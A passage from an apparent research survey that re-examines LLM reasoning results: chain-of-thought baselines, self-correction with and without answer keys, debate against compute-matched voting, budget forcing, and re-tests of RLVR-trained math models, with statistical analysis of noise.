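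Chain-of-thought still produced large gains on mathematics against both baselines. The median open-weight model gained 50.0 points on GSM8K against the requested baseline and 58.9 against the forced one. On MATH-500, the median gains were 31.3 and 43.6 points. Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model from December 2025, almost never wrote long answers on GSM8K when asked not to, and it gained about 41 points against either baseline. The original paper on "Let's think step by step" had reported a gain of 30.3 points on GSM8K. The benefit of written reasoning reported in 2022 therefore still holds for many newer models, provided the baseline does not already include such reasoning.

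Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons with a direct-answer baseline and found that 16 did nothing to prevent the model from reasoning. That count somewhat overstates the problem, because at least four of the 16, including Wei and colleagues' original study, used example questions with answers alone. In the new experiments, five such examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, so this kind of baseline probably contains little reasoning. But some of the constraints in the other four comparisons look weak. The Re-Reading paper ended its baseline prompt with the cue "A:", and GPT-3.5 still often wrote step-by-step solutions to the paper's arithmetic problems.

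### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

The effect of long answers on a measured gain follows from a simple model. Let C be the accuracy with chain-of-thought and F the accuracy of forced answers. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

requested accuracy = w × C + (1 − w) × F

and subtracting this from C gives

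gain over the requested baseline = (1 − w) × (C − F)

The gain over the requested baseline is thus the gain over the forced baseline multiplied by 1 − w, where w is the share of requests for the answer alone that get long answers. On the 398 MATH-500 problems, Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of these requests. Its gain over the forced baseline was 16.0 points, so its predicted gain over the requested baseline is 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9). If one team reported the 16.0-point gain and another re-tested it with a requested baseline, the retained gain would be only 2.7 / 16.0 = 0.17, even though both teams had measured the same model correctly.

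The next table gives the same calculation for smaller samples of 100 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | w | Gain over forced baseline | Predicted gain over requested baseline | Measured gain over requested baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The formula fits Qwen4-Max unusually well, because all 80 of its long answers that the judge read contained a reasoning step. Its assumptions hold only roughly for the open-weight models. Their long answers on MATH-500 were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% on the same questions with chain-of-thought and 17.7% when the models were forced to answer. Models also tended to write more on harder questions, so the questions with long answers were not a random sample.

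The correction fails on HotpotQA. The close match in the table is not evidence that it works there, since multiplying by 0.99 changes almost nothing. Many HotpotQA answers are long names, so a reply can exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning, and only 20% of the replies over that limit contained a reasoning step. Raising the limit to 64 tokens did not help, because it missed 87% of the replies that did contain reasoning. Ariel and colleagues had predicted that long answers would account for at least half of the variation among models in the difference between the two baselines, but they accounted for 1% to 2%. Chain-of-thought also raised the median model's score by only 0.7 points, so there was little gain to correct.

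The forced baseline also has problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked for the answer alone and 50.7% when forced, although it gave long answers to only 4% of the requests. Beginning the answer for the model evidently improved its answers in some way unrelated to reasoning. Across the panel, however, short requested answers scored close to forced answers to the same questions, so the general damage seen in *Thinking Inertia* does not seem to have affected this experiment much.

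### Comparisons between models

Because models differ so much in how often they reason unprompted, the baseline also affects which of them seem to benefit most. Ariel and colleagues checked which model in every pair gained more under each baseline. The order reversed for 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing only the prompt template reversed 4% to 8% of pairs. Some reversals involved models with nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines also changed order. The exact rates are uncertain because they come from a few dozen related models.

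The choice of baseline changes some published conclusions. Kojima and colleagues reported that the gain from chain-of-thought grows with model size. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight model families against the requested baseline, but in only four against the forced one. On GSM8K, showing five example questions with bare answers lowered scores by 5.7 points relative to the requested baseline but raised them by 2.9 relative to the forced one. The loss occurred because many models still reasoned under the requested baseline and the examples stopped them, whereas the forced baseline had already prevented reasoning.

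Chain-of-thought helped more on symbolic tasks than on language tasks under both baselines, as Sprague and colleagues had found. Wei and colleagues had found that it lowers the scores of small models, but this rarely held under either baseline. The smallest model lost accuracy in at most three of the eight series each time.

The Wharton finding that chain-of-thought prompting mainly helps models that do not reason unprompted depends partly on its baselines, which either asked for the answer alone or gave no instruction. With no instruction, a model may reason anyway. As the share of baseline answers in which it does so approaches 100%, the measured gain from the prompt approaches zero, however much the model benefits from reasoning. The finding can still help someone decide whether to add the prompt, but it does not show that reasoning helps newer models less.

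### Which failed replications the baseline can explain

In 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues found no overall gain from the step-by-step prompt over a baseline that let models write anything before the final answer. When Ariel and colleagues also gave no instruction about working, w was 100% on GSM8K. That makes 1 − w zero, so the formula predicts no gain even if written reasoning raises accuracy by 50 points. This is a good explanation for the missing gain on NumGLUE, the arithmetic benchmark in the 2024 replication. It also fits the re-reading experiments, where the step-by-step prompt improved arithmetic results for text-davinci-003 but not for GPT-3.5.

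Reasoning in the baseline does not explain the null results on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, because the original paper had also found no gain on them. The result on HotpotQA, which also depends heavily on facts, supports this. Chain-of-thought lowered average accuracy there by 1.3 points compared with the forced baseline. Reasoning in the baseline also does not explain why GPT-3.5, which often answered briefly, did not gain significantly. The choice of questions and the small samples are more likely reasons.

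Reasoning in the baseline could hide a gain from emotional prompts or expert roles only if those prompts worked by making models reason more. The average emotional phrase raised scores by only about 1 point in the original data, and the expert role in the IBM study added nothing to a plain request for steps. Leviathan and colleagues observed that reasoning models often repeat parts of the user's request on their own, which could explain why repeating the prompt adds little when reasoning is on. It cannot easily explain why repetition lowered scores in the IBM study for models without a reasoning mode.

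Whether the gain from step-by-step prompting survives replication depends on which claim is tested. One claim is that adding an instruction to reason step by step raises accuracy over the prompt people would otherwise use. On many newer models, that gain is now small or absent in mathematics. The other claim is that writing out the reasoning raises accuracy over answering without reasoning, and that gain remains large. This second claim is becoming harder to test because the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

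## Self-correction, debate and repeated sampling at equal compute, 2023 to 2026

Most of the prompting methods covered so far need only one call to the model per question. Others use several calls to have the model revise its own answer, have copies of it debate, or take the most common of many answers (voting). Extra calls can raise accuracy on their own, so a fair test gives the baseline as many calls as the new method. In such tests, voting kept its gain. Debate usually beat a single answer but not a vote using the same number of calls, and self-correction lowered accuracy unless the model had outside information about its mistakes.

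### How the methods work

In self-correction, as *Self-Refine* (2023) describes it, the model writes an answer, then feedback on that answer, then a revised answer. It repeats the last two steps until a stopping condition is met. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023) introduced a similar loop called RCI. In *Reflexion* (2023), the model turns feedback on a failed attempt into a written reflection and reads it before trying again. *Reflexion* reported improvements of 20% on HotpotQA and up to 11% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks.

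In debate, several copies of a model answer independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and updates its own, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. Compared with a single answer, debate raised accuracy from 77.0% to 85.0% on GSM8K, from 67.0% to 81.8% on arithmetic expressions, and from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU.

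*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) uses a simpler method, voting. It samples several chain-of-thought answers to the same question and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gives the reported gain on GSM8K as 17.9 points.

*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) replaces the vote with a search. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The model proposes next steps, rates each new position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and continues from the most promising ones. The search did far better than GPT-4 with ordinary chain-of-thought, which solves only 4% of these games, as *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) notes.

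### Self-correction without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that RCI and Reflexion had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the first answer was right, the loop ended, so the model could not change it to a wrong one. RCI had reported gains of about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonsenseQA under this rule. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of self-correction with the rule, then repeated the test without it, so that the model had to judge its own answers.

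| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Corrected, with answer key | Corrected, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The six original gains reproduced with the answer key, but every score fell without it. Some of the losses, such as GPT-3.5's 1.2 points on GSM8K, are within the noise.

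CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Suppose a program had used the answer key to keep the right answers and had replaced each wrong one with up to two random guesses among the untried options. Its accuracy would have been about 88%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% when it corrected itself with the help of the answer key, so about 12 points of its 13.9-point gain could have come from guessing.

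Revision raises accuracy only if the model fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. A model that starts at 90% accuracy has nine right answers for each wrong one, so to break even it must be nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and when it did change an answer's correctness, it more often spoiled a right one. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the feedback request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

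Self-Refine's gain on one task came from an unclear first prompt. The task was to write coherent text using all of 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback prompt clearly asked for all of them. Self-Refine originally raised word coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues re-ran the same prompts on a version of GPT-3.5, coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then put the full requirement in the first prompt, which raised the first attempt's coverage to 81.8%, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%.

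### Debate and voting with nine answers each

Du and colleagues compared debate with voting, but only with a vote among three answers. Debate led by 85.0% to 81.0% on GSM8K, with standard errors of about 4 points on each score, so the difference could easily have been noise. The comparison was also unequal, because three copies of a model that answer once and then debate for two rounds produce nine answers, three times as many as the vote used.

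Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original prompts and a version of GPT-3.5. They used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions instead of the original 100.

| Method | Answers per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 76.7 |
| Vote | 3 | 82.5 |
| Debate, one round | 6 | 83.2 |
| Vote | 6 | 85.3 |
| Debate, two rounds | 9 | 83.0 |
| Vote | 9 | 88.2 |

Debate scores 83.0, which is 6.3 points higher than a single answer (76.7), with a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is 79% of the reported 8.0-point gain, so the gain survives. However, debate scores 5.2 points lower than a vote over the same number of answers (88.2), with a standard error of about 1.4 points. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second shows whether the discussion itself is useful.

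A compute-matched baseline gets the same resources as the new method. Researchers can match the number of calls or tokens, the cost, or the running time. If they match calls, debate still processes many more tokens than a vote, because each copy of the model has to read the others' answers.

### Why voting gains more than discussion

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, explain the gain from voting with a simple model. Suppose a model answers a particular question correctly with probability p on each attempt, and its wrong answers are all the same. A vote of nine succeeds if at least five answers are right:

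P(success) = Σ C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nine answers are right. If p is 0.6, the vote succeeds 73% of the time, and if p is 0.4, only 27% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. In practice, wrong answers often differ from one another, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

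Repeated sampling works best when the answers are independent, and debate makes them less independent. Wang and colleagues found that the diversity of answers fell with each round of a debate among six copies of GPT-3.5. If the copies settle on a wrong answer early, later rounds tend to reinforce it.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) proposes that a round of debate leaves the copies' expected accuracy unchanged, so any gain comes from the voting. The measurements partly fit this. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy from the first round to the fifth changed little on CommonsenseQA (82.3% to 83.4%) and stayed at 80.2% on professional medicine, but it fell on GSM8K (77.4% to 72.9%) and formal logic (49.4% to 40.5%).

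In a debate, each copy of the model uses tokens to read the other copies' answers, which leaves fewer for its own reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model with a fixed token budget, that debate can beat voting only if those answers raise the highest accuracy a copy could reach.

### Larger comparisons, 2023 to 2026

Wang and colleagues limited each method to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. This allowed a vote over 20 sampled answers, a three-round debate among six copies of the model, or ten Reflexion attempts with nine reflections. Reflexion did worst overall. Voting beat both debate and Reflexion on GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA and TheoremQA (a set of university-level problems), and did about as well as they did on HotpotQA.

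In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) compared several debate methods with voting and other prompting strategies, using GPT-3.5 on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. No method was best on every benchmark, and debate did not reliably beat voting. They also chose each method's settings on some benchmarks and tested them on another of the same type, so that no setting was chosen for its test score. In that test, only voting and one debate method did better than a single answer on the non-medical benchmarks.

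They also made a case for debate. When they told the agents (the model copies in a debate) to agree with each other 90% of the time, a method called Multi-Persona, in which an "angel" and a "devil" argue before a judge, went from worst to best on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Debate may therefore be hard to tune rather than inherently weak. But the researchers chose the 90% setting using 376 MedQA questions, so the result is partly tuned to the test, and the setting did not transfer well to the model Mixtral 8x7B. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most debate designs follow convention rather than systematic comparison, so better designs may remain untested.

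Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, using about six calls per question, in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*). No method significantly beat a single chain-of-thought answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Voting usually scored highest where it applied. With GPT-4o-mini, however, debate still beat a plain single answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, consistent with the original papers.

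This comparison is somewhat unfair to debate because the chain-of-thought baseline asked the model to think step by step, while Du and colleagues' method, as Zhang and colleagues ran it, did not. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with the plain prompt, 74.7% with debate and 80.7% with chain-of-thought, so debate added 9.4 points to a weaker prompt. Adding chain-of-thought to the debates consistently improved them. Zhang and colleagues also overstate the failure in their text. They write that this method lost to chain-of-thought on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but their table shows it ahead on GSM8K and MATH. On MATH it even beat voting, by 75.4% to 74.0%.

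In the largest re-test, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (September 2026), Ferreira, Liu and Zheng ran more than 5,500 debates and control runs with 23 open-weight models. They compared three-agent, three-round debates with votes over nine answers, using 100 questions per task.

| Task | Single answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
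| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate beat a single answer on every task except arithmetic, where scores were already high. The only significant difference between debate and voting was on CommonsenseQA, where debate did worse (p = .011). The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because it used more input tokens, and it took 1.6 times as long.

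At first, a technical error made debate look worse than it was. Some models wrote so much that the transcript filled the context window, the maximum amount of text the software can handle at once. The models then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. After Ferreira and colleagues enlarged the window, the gap by which debate trailed voting in one set of comparisons fell from 1.84 points to 0.06.

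Other results from 2026 are similar. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that standard debate beat single-answer baselines on most datasets, though adversarial versions often did worse. *Statistical Scouting* found that debate beat voting slightly on average under matched budgets, but many of the wins and losses cancelled out. Debate's gain over a single answer has therefore survived several times, but there is little evidence that debate generally beats voting.

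### Debate among different models

Zhang and colleagues found that the best debate mixing two different models scored slightly lower than a single chain-of-thought call to the stronger model. They were testing the argument, made by defenders of debate, that different models can correct each other, while copies of one model make the same mistakes. Each response in the mixed debates came at random from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. The best mixed debate averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 77.0% for GPT-4o-mini alone with chain-of-thought and 72.5% for the average of the two models' chain-of-thought scores.

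Ferreira and colleagues used a stricter baseline. They formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower than the vote (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61), and 0.93 points lower on a second set of questions. Mixing models helped on some knowledge tasks, where teams of weaker models beat their best member by 10 points or more. In those cases, debate scored 13.5 points above the best member and voting scored 16.4 points above.

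Debate overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities in mixed teams, against 42.9% in teams of identical models, and nearly all the improvement came from the first exchange. Voting with the same number of calls did at least as well. The one significant exception was a 2.8-point gain for debate on MMLU, in teams of four models with the weakest one duplicated. Most of the models were small, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

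Papers on newer debate methods report better results. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that competing agents try to mislead each other, while agents seeking consensus drop useful disagreements too soon. Its collaborative method, using pairs of different models, beat earlier debate methods at tasks such as finding errors, but this does not show that debate beats voting. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) reports that a debate method with a memory of past experience had higher average accuracy than a vote of nine on three models. The method's developers ran that test, and they matched the number of model calls rather than the number of tokens.

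### External checkers, search and training to revise

Huang and colleagues' negative result applies to models that have only their own judgement to go on. In programming tasks, a programmer can also run the model's program on test cases and give the model the error messages. In Zhang and colleagues' re-test, AgentVerse, a method that runs the agents' programs and shows them the results, scored 85.6% on HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini, against 78.1% for chain-of-thought. That is a gain over a single answer, but the study had no compute-matched baseline that sampled several programs and used the same test results to choose among them.

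The claim for Tree of Thoughts is better tested. Wang and colleagues found that with GPT-4 it beat voting on the Game of 24 by a wide margin, even after accounting for compute, because voting stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5 it lost to voting, so the search seems to need a model that can judge which positions are promising. It also uses a lot of compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the original experiment used around 280 calls per game, four for each of about 70 positions.

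Developers can also train a model to revise its answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a training method after which the model's second attempts were more accurate than its first by 4.4 points on MATH and 12.2 points on HumanEval. On MATH, the rate at which the model changed right answers to wrong ones fell from 15.8% before training to 1.4%, while the rate at which it fixed wrong answers rose from 9.5% to 14.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving right answers alone. These are the developers' own results, so they show that self-correction can be trained but do not count as independent replication.

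### Budget forcing

Budget forcing controls how long a model reasons before it gives a single answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions and then applied this method. They shortened the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, which forced the model to answer. They lengthened it by replacing that marker with the word "Wait" when the model generated it. Accuracy on AIME'24 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%.

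That gain is two more correct answers out of 30 questions. Even if budget forcing fixed two answers and spoiled none, two changes would go in the same direction by chance half the time. The 56.7% was also the best score among several settings. Adding "Wait" twice gave 53.3%, one more correct answer than without budget forcing, and left the MATH500 score at 93.0%.

Muennighoff and colleagues also concluded that longer reasoning, produced by budget forcing, beats voting. But they ran the vote on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before its extra training, so the comparison mixed the effects of budget forcing and training. They later applied a search method to the trained model, with a separate model scoring the steps, and the search improved more with extra computation than longer reasoning did.

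Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, reanalysed the outputs that the s1 team had released and ran new tests on four other models. He found that accuracy rose with reasoning length mostly because low length limits cut answers short. These limits make the model answer before it has finished, so raising them restores the lost accuracy. Adding "Wait" to s1's output made the model switch between right and wrong answers on a few questions, while most answers stayed the same.

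The next table gives Wu's average AIME'24 accuracy over repeated runs of the four other models.

| Model | No "Wait" | One "Wait" | Two "Wait"s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 |

Three of the four models improved slightly. The largest gain, 3.3 points, is one more correct answer per run. Wu also added "Wait" in a new request containing the whole conversation, while the s1 team added it inside the model's reasoning, so this is not an exact replication.

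Tests on other reasoning models also found no steady gain. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) tried up to eight extensions on versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Accuracy dipped at eight extensions for one version and fell throughout for another. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), forcing a model to continue added about 2,600 tokens per answer on AIME, but accuracy stopped rising at a limit of 16,000 tokens in tests that went up to 64,000.

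The gain from adding "Wait" has therefore not survived, but cutting reasoning short can be useful when the token limit is tight. *Budget Internalization* also tested a model on AIME problems with a total limit of 4,216 tokens. The model solved 0.6% of them when left to run until the limit, because it almost never finished by then, and 9.4% when the researchers stopped its reasoning early and made it answer.

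## Reinforcement-learning gains of early 2025 under one test protocol

In early 2025, many research teams trained small open models further and reported large gains in competition mathematics. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested these models under one protocol in April 2025 and added newer and larger ones in an October revision. Whether a gain survived depended mostly on the starting model. Reinforcement learning greatly improved base models, which have only learned to predict text. Most early gains reported from further training of models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 did not survive, with DeepScaleR the clearest exception.

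### Why the training papers multiplied after DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open model that writes a long chain-of-thought before it answers. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts a problem with a known answer, a program checks the model's final answer, and training makes correct attempts more likely. Nobody has to write or grade solutions, so a team needs only problems and their answers.

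DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, earning a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

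DeepSeek also released smaller models that it had "distilled" from R1 by training them to imitate R1's written solutions, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters, few enough for a small laboratory to train. Because the method was published and the model was free, many outside teams applied RLVR to it. Others applied RLVR directly to base models, as DeepSeek had done to make its experimental model R1-Zero. Most of the base models these teams used came from Alibaba's Qwen family.

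### Six benchmarks and one software stack

Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded the models these teams had released and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks: AIME'24, AIME'25, AMC'23, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. AIME'25 has 30 questions, like AIME'24, and AMC'23 has 40 from an easier US competition. Minerva is a set of university-level science and mathematics problems. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a paper on a training method, lists 272 questions for Minerva and 675 for OlympiadBench. Its version of AMC'23 has 83 questions, so scores that two papers report on "AMC'23" can come from different tests.

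The team ran each model with ten seeds on AIME and AMC and with three on the larger benchmarks. All runs used the LightEval harness on rented machines with the same type of processor. Models could write up to 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 if they were built on Qwen2.5-Math. The team tuned each model's temperature and top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. Choosing the best-scoring settings can inflate a model's score (the winner's curse), but the team tuned the baselines the same way, so much of that bias should cancel in the gains.

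### How much a score changes without any training

Before comparing methods, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much nine models' scores changed when they varied one part of the test at a time.

| Change to the test | Largest difference in score |
|---|---|
| Random seed, 20 runs per model | 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | 8 points |
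| Harness | 4.5 points |

The paper describes the effect of the random seed as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest runs, because no standard deviation in its results exceeds 9. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so a 15-point difference is four or five questions.

The hardware effect may be partly seed noise. Machines differ slightly in how they round a model's calculations, and this occasionally changes a token and then the rest of a long solution, much as a new seed can. Two ten-run averages on AIME'24 often differ by about 3 points by chance, and the 8-point difference was the largest among several models and machines.

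The evidence that the choice of harness affects scores is weaker. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% on AIME'24 with both LightEval and another harness, Evalchemy, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with LightEval and 17.7% with Evalchemy. These scores are averages over three seeds, and the standard error of the 4.5-point difference is about 2.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Low output limits reduced scores by cutting solutions short. Most models did best with a mathematics instruction inside their own chat template, the format that marks where the user's text ends and the model's begins. Leaving out the template also lowered scores, especially for instruction-tuned models, although some base models may do better without one. A fair test therefore needs to fit the prompt to each model.

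Averaging more runs reduces seed noise. The next table shows the standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's average score on AIME'24, calculated from the variances in the October paper. The last column is the smallest gain that would be significant if the new model's scores were equally noisy.

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Smallest significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 17.5 |
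| 5 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Other teams have measured similar noise. *Stepwise Think-Critique* averaged eight answers per question on AIME'24 and found a standard deviation of 2.0 points across 16 seeds. With 32 answers per question, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points. Noise is much smaller on MATH500, where the standard deviation is about 1.1 points even for a single run.

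In April, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommended at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. In October they called 30 runs a minimal standard, but most AIME scores in the revised results are unchanged ten-seed averages.

### Testing two gains on AIME'24

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds. Two of the models trained from it, DeepScaleR and Open-RS2, scored 37.0% (standard deviation 6.6) and 31.3% (7.7). With ten runs each, the standard error of a gain is

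standard error = √(s₁² ÷ 10 + s₂² ÷ 10)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. DeepScaleR's gain is 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, so it is 3.2 standard errors from zero. Open-RS2's gain is 2.6 points with a standard error of 2.9, or 0.9 standard errors. By this test only DeepScaleR's gain is significant. The 95% interval for Open-RS2 runs from about −3 to +8 points, so the method may still help, but the re-test could not distinguish its gain from zero.

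DeepScaleR's gain is significant here, although the paper's opening figure gives a different impression. The figure shows the new models' gains within the range of scores that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B reached under different seeds and settings, and according to its caption, the methods do not significantly outperform that model. But single runs vary about three times as much as ten-run averages, so a gain can fall within the range of single runs and still be significant.

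### Uncertainty from the choice of questions

The calculation above treats the 30 questions as fixed. It shows that DeepScaleR would probably beat its baseline again on AIME'24, but a claim about mathematical reasoning has to hold on other questions too. For example, on *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, one model's scores varied by less than 0.5 points across three seeds. The paper warns against using this figure to compare models because the choice of questions is the largest source of uncertainty.

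A rough calculation shows the size of this effect on AIME. If the 30 questions were a random draw from a large pool, the variance of a single run's score would be

variance = p × (1 − p) ÷ 30

where p is the model's accuracy on the whole pool. For p = 0.287, the standard deviation is 8.3 points. Randomness in the model's answers accounts for 6.3 points of this. Variances add, so the choice of questions contributes √(8.3² − 6.3²), or about 5 points. More runs do not reduce that part at all.

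Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this uncertainty, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. In October, Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore reported paired tests, which compare the two models question by question. These tests still leave the uncertainty that arises when a method helps on only some questions.

DeepScaleR's 8.3-point gain on AIME'24 missed the strict threshold of p < .01 in this test, though its 8.0-point gain on AIME'25 was significant at p < .001. FastCuRL's gain on AIME'24 was smaller, at 7.6 points, but met the p < .01 threshold, presumably because it was spread more evenly over the questions.

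The two methods' results differ more for Open Reasoner Zero, a model trained from a Qwen base model. Its gain of 11.7 points on AIME'24 is 8.6 standard errors from zero when the standard error reflects only variation between seeds, but the gain was not significant at p < .01 in the paired test. With 30 questions, that implies a standard error of at least 4.2 points, three times the 1.4 points calculated from the seeds.

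Repeating the same training with a different seed produces a different model, which adds uncertainty. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one SFT recipe and found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual error bar from sampling. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* found much less variation, about 0.3 points over three training runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the released models, so their results don't measure how often retraining with the same recipe would produce an equally good model.

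### RLVR on distilled models

The table gives the gains over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B in the October results. One dagger marks p < .01 and two mark p < .001.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 1.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 | 2.4 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
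| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| ZR1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 4.0†† |
| II-Thought | 3.3 | 1.7 | 8.0† | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.5† |
| FastCuRL | 7.6† | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.6†† | 0.3 | 4.3†† |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 8.0†† | 4.7 | 2.9†† | 0.5 | 3.1†† |
| DisCO | 10.3 | 9.4† | 7.3† | 2.5† | 2.2 | 6.2†† |
| Nemotron-RR | 19.6†† | 10.7† | 15.5†† | 6.1†† | 7.0†† | 10.4†† |

None of the three Open-RS models had a significant gain in the re-test, although their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some of these benchmarks. STILL-3 and two models called L1 also had no significant gain, but the L1 models were trained mainly to give shorter answers rather than more accurate ones.

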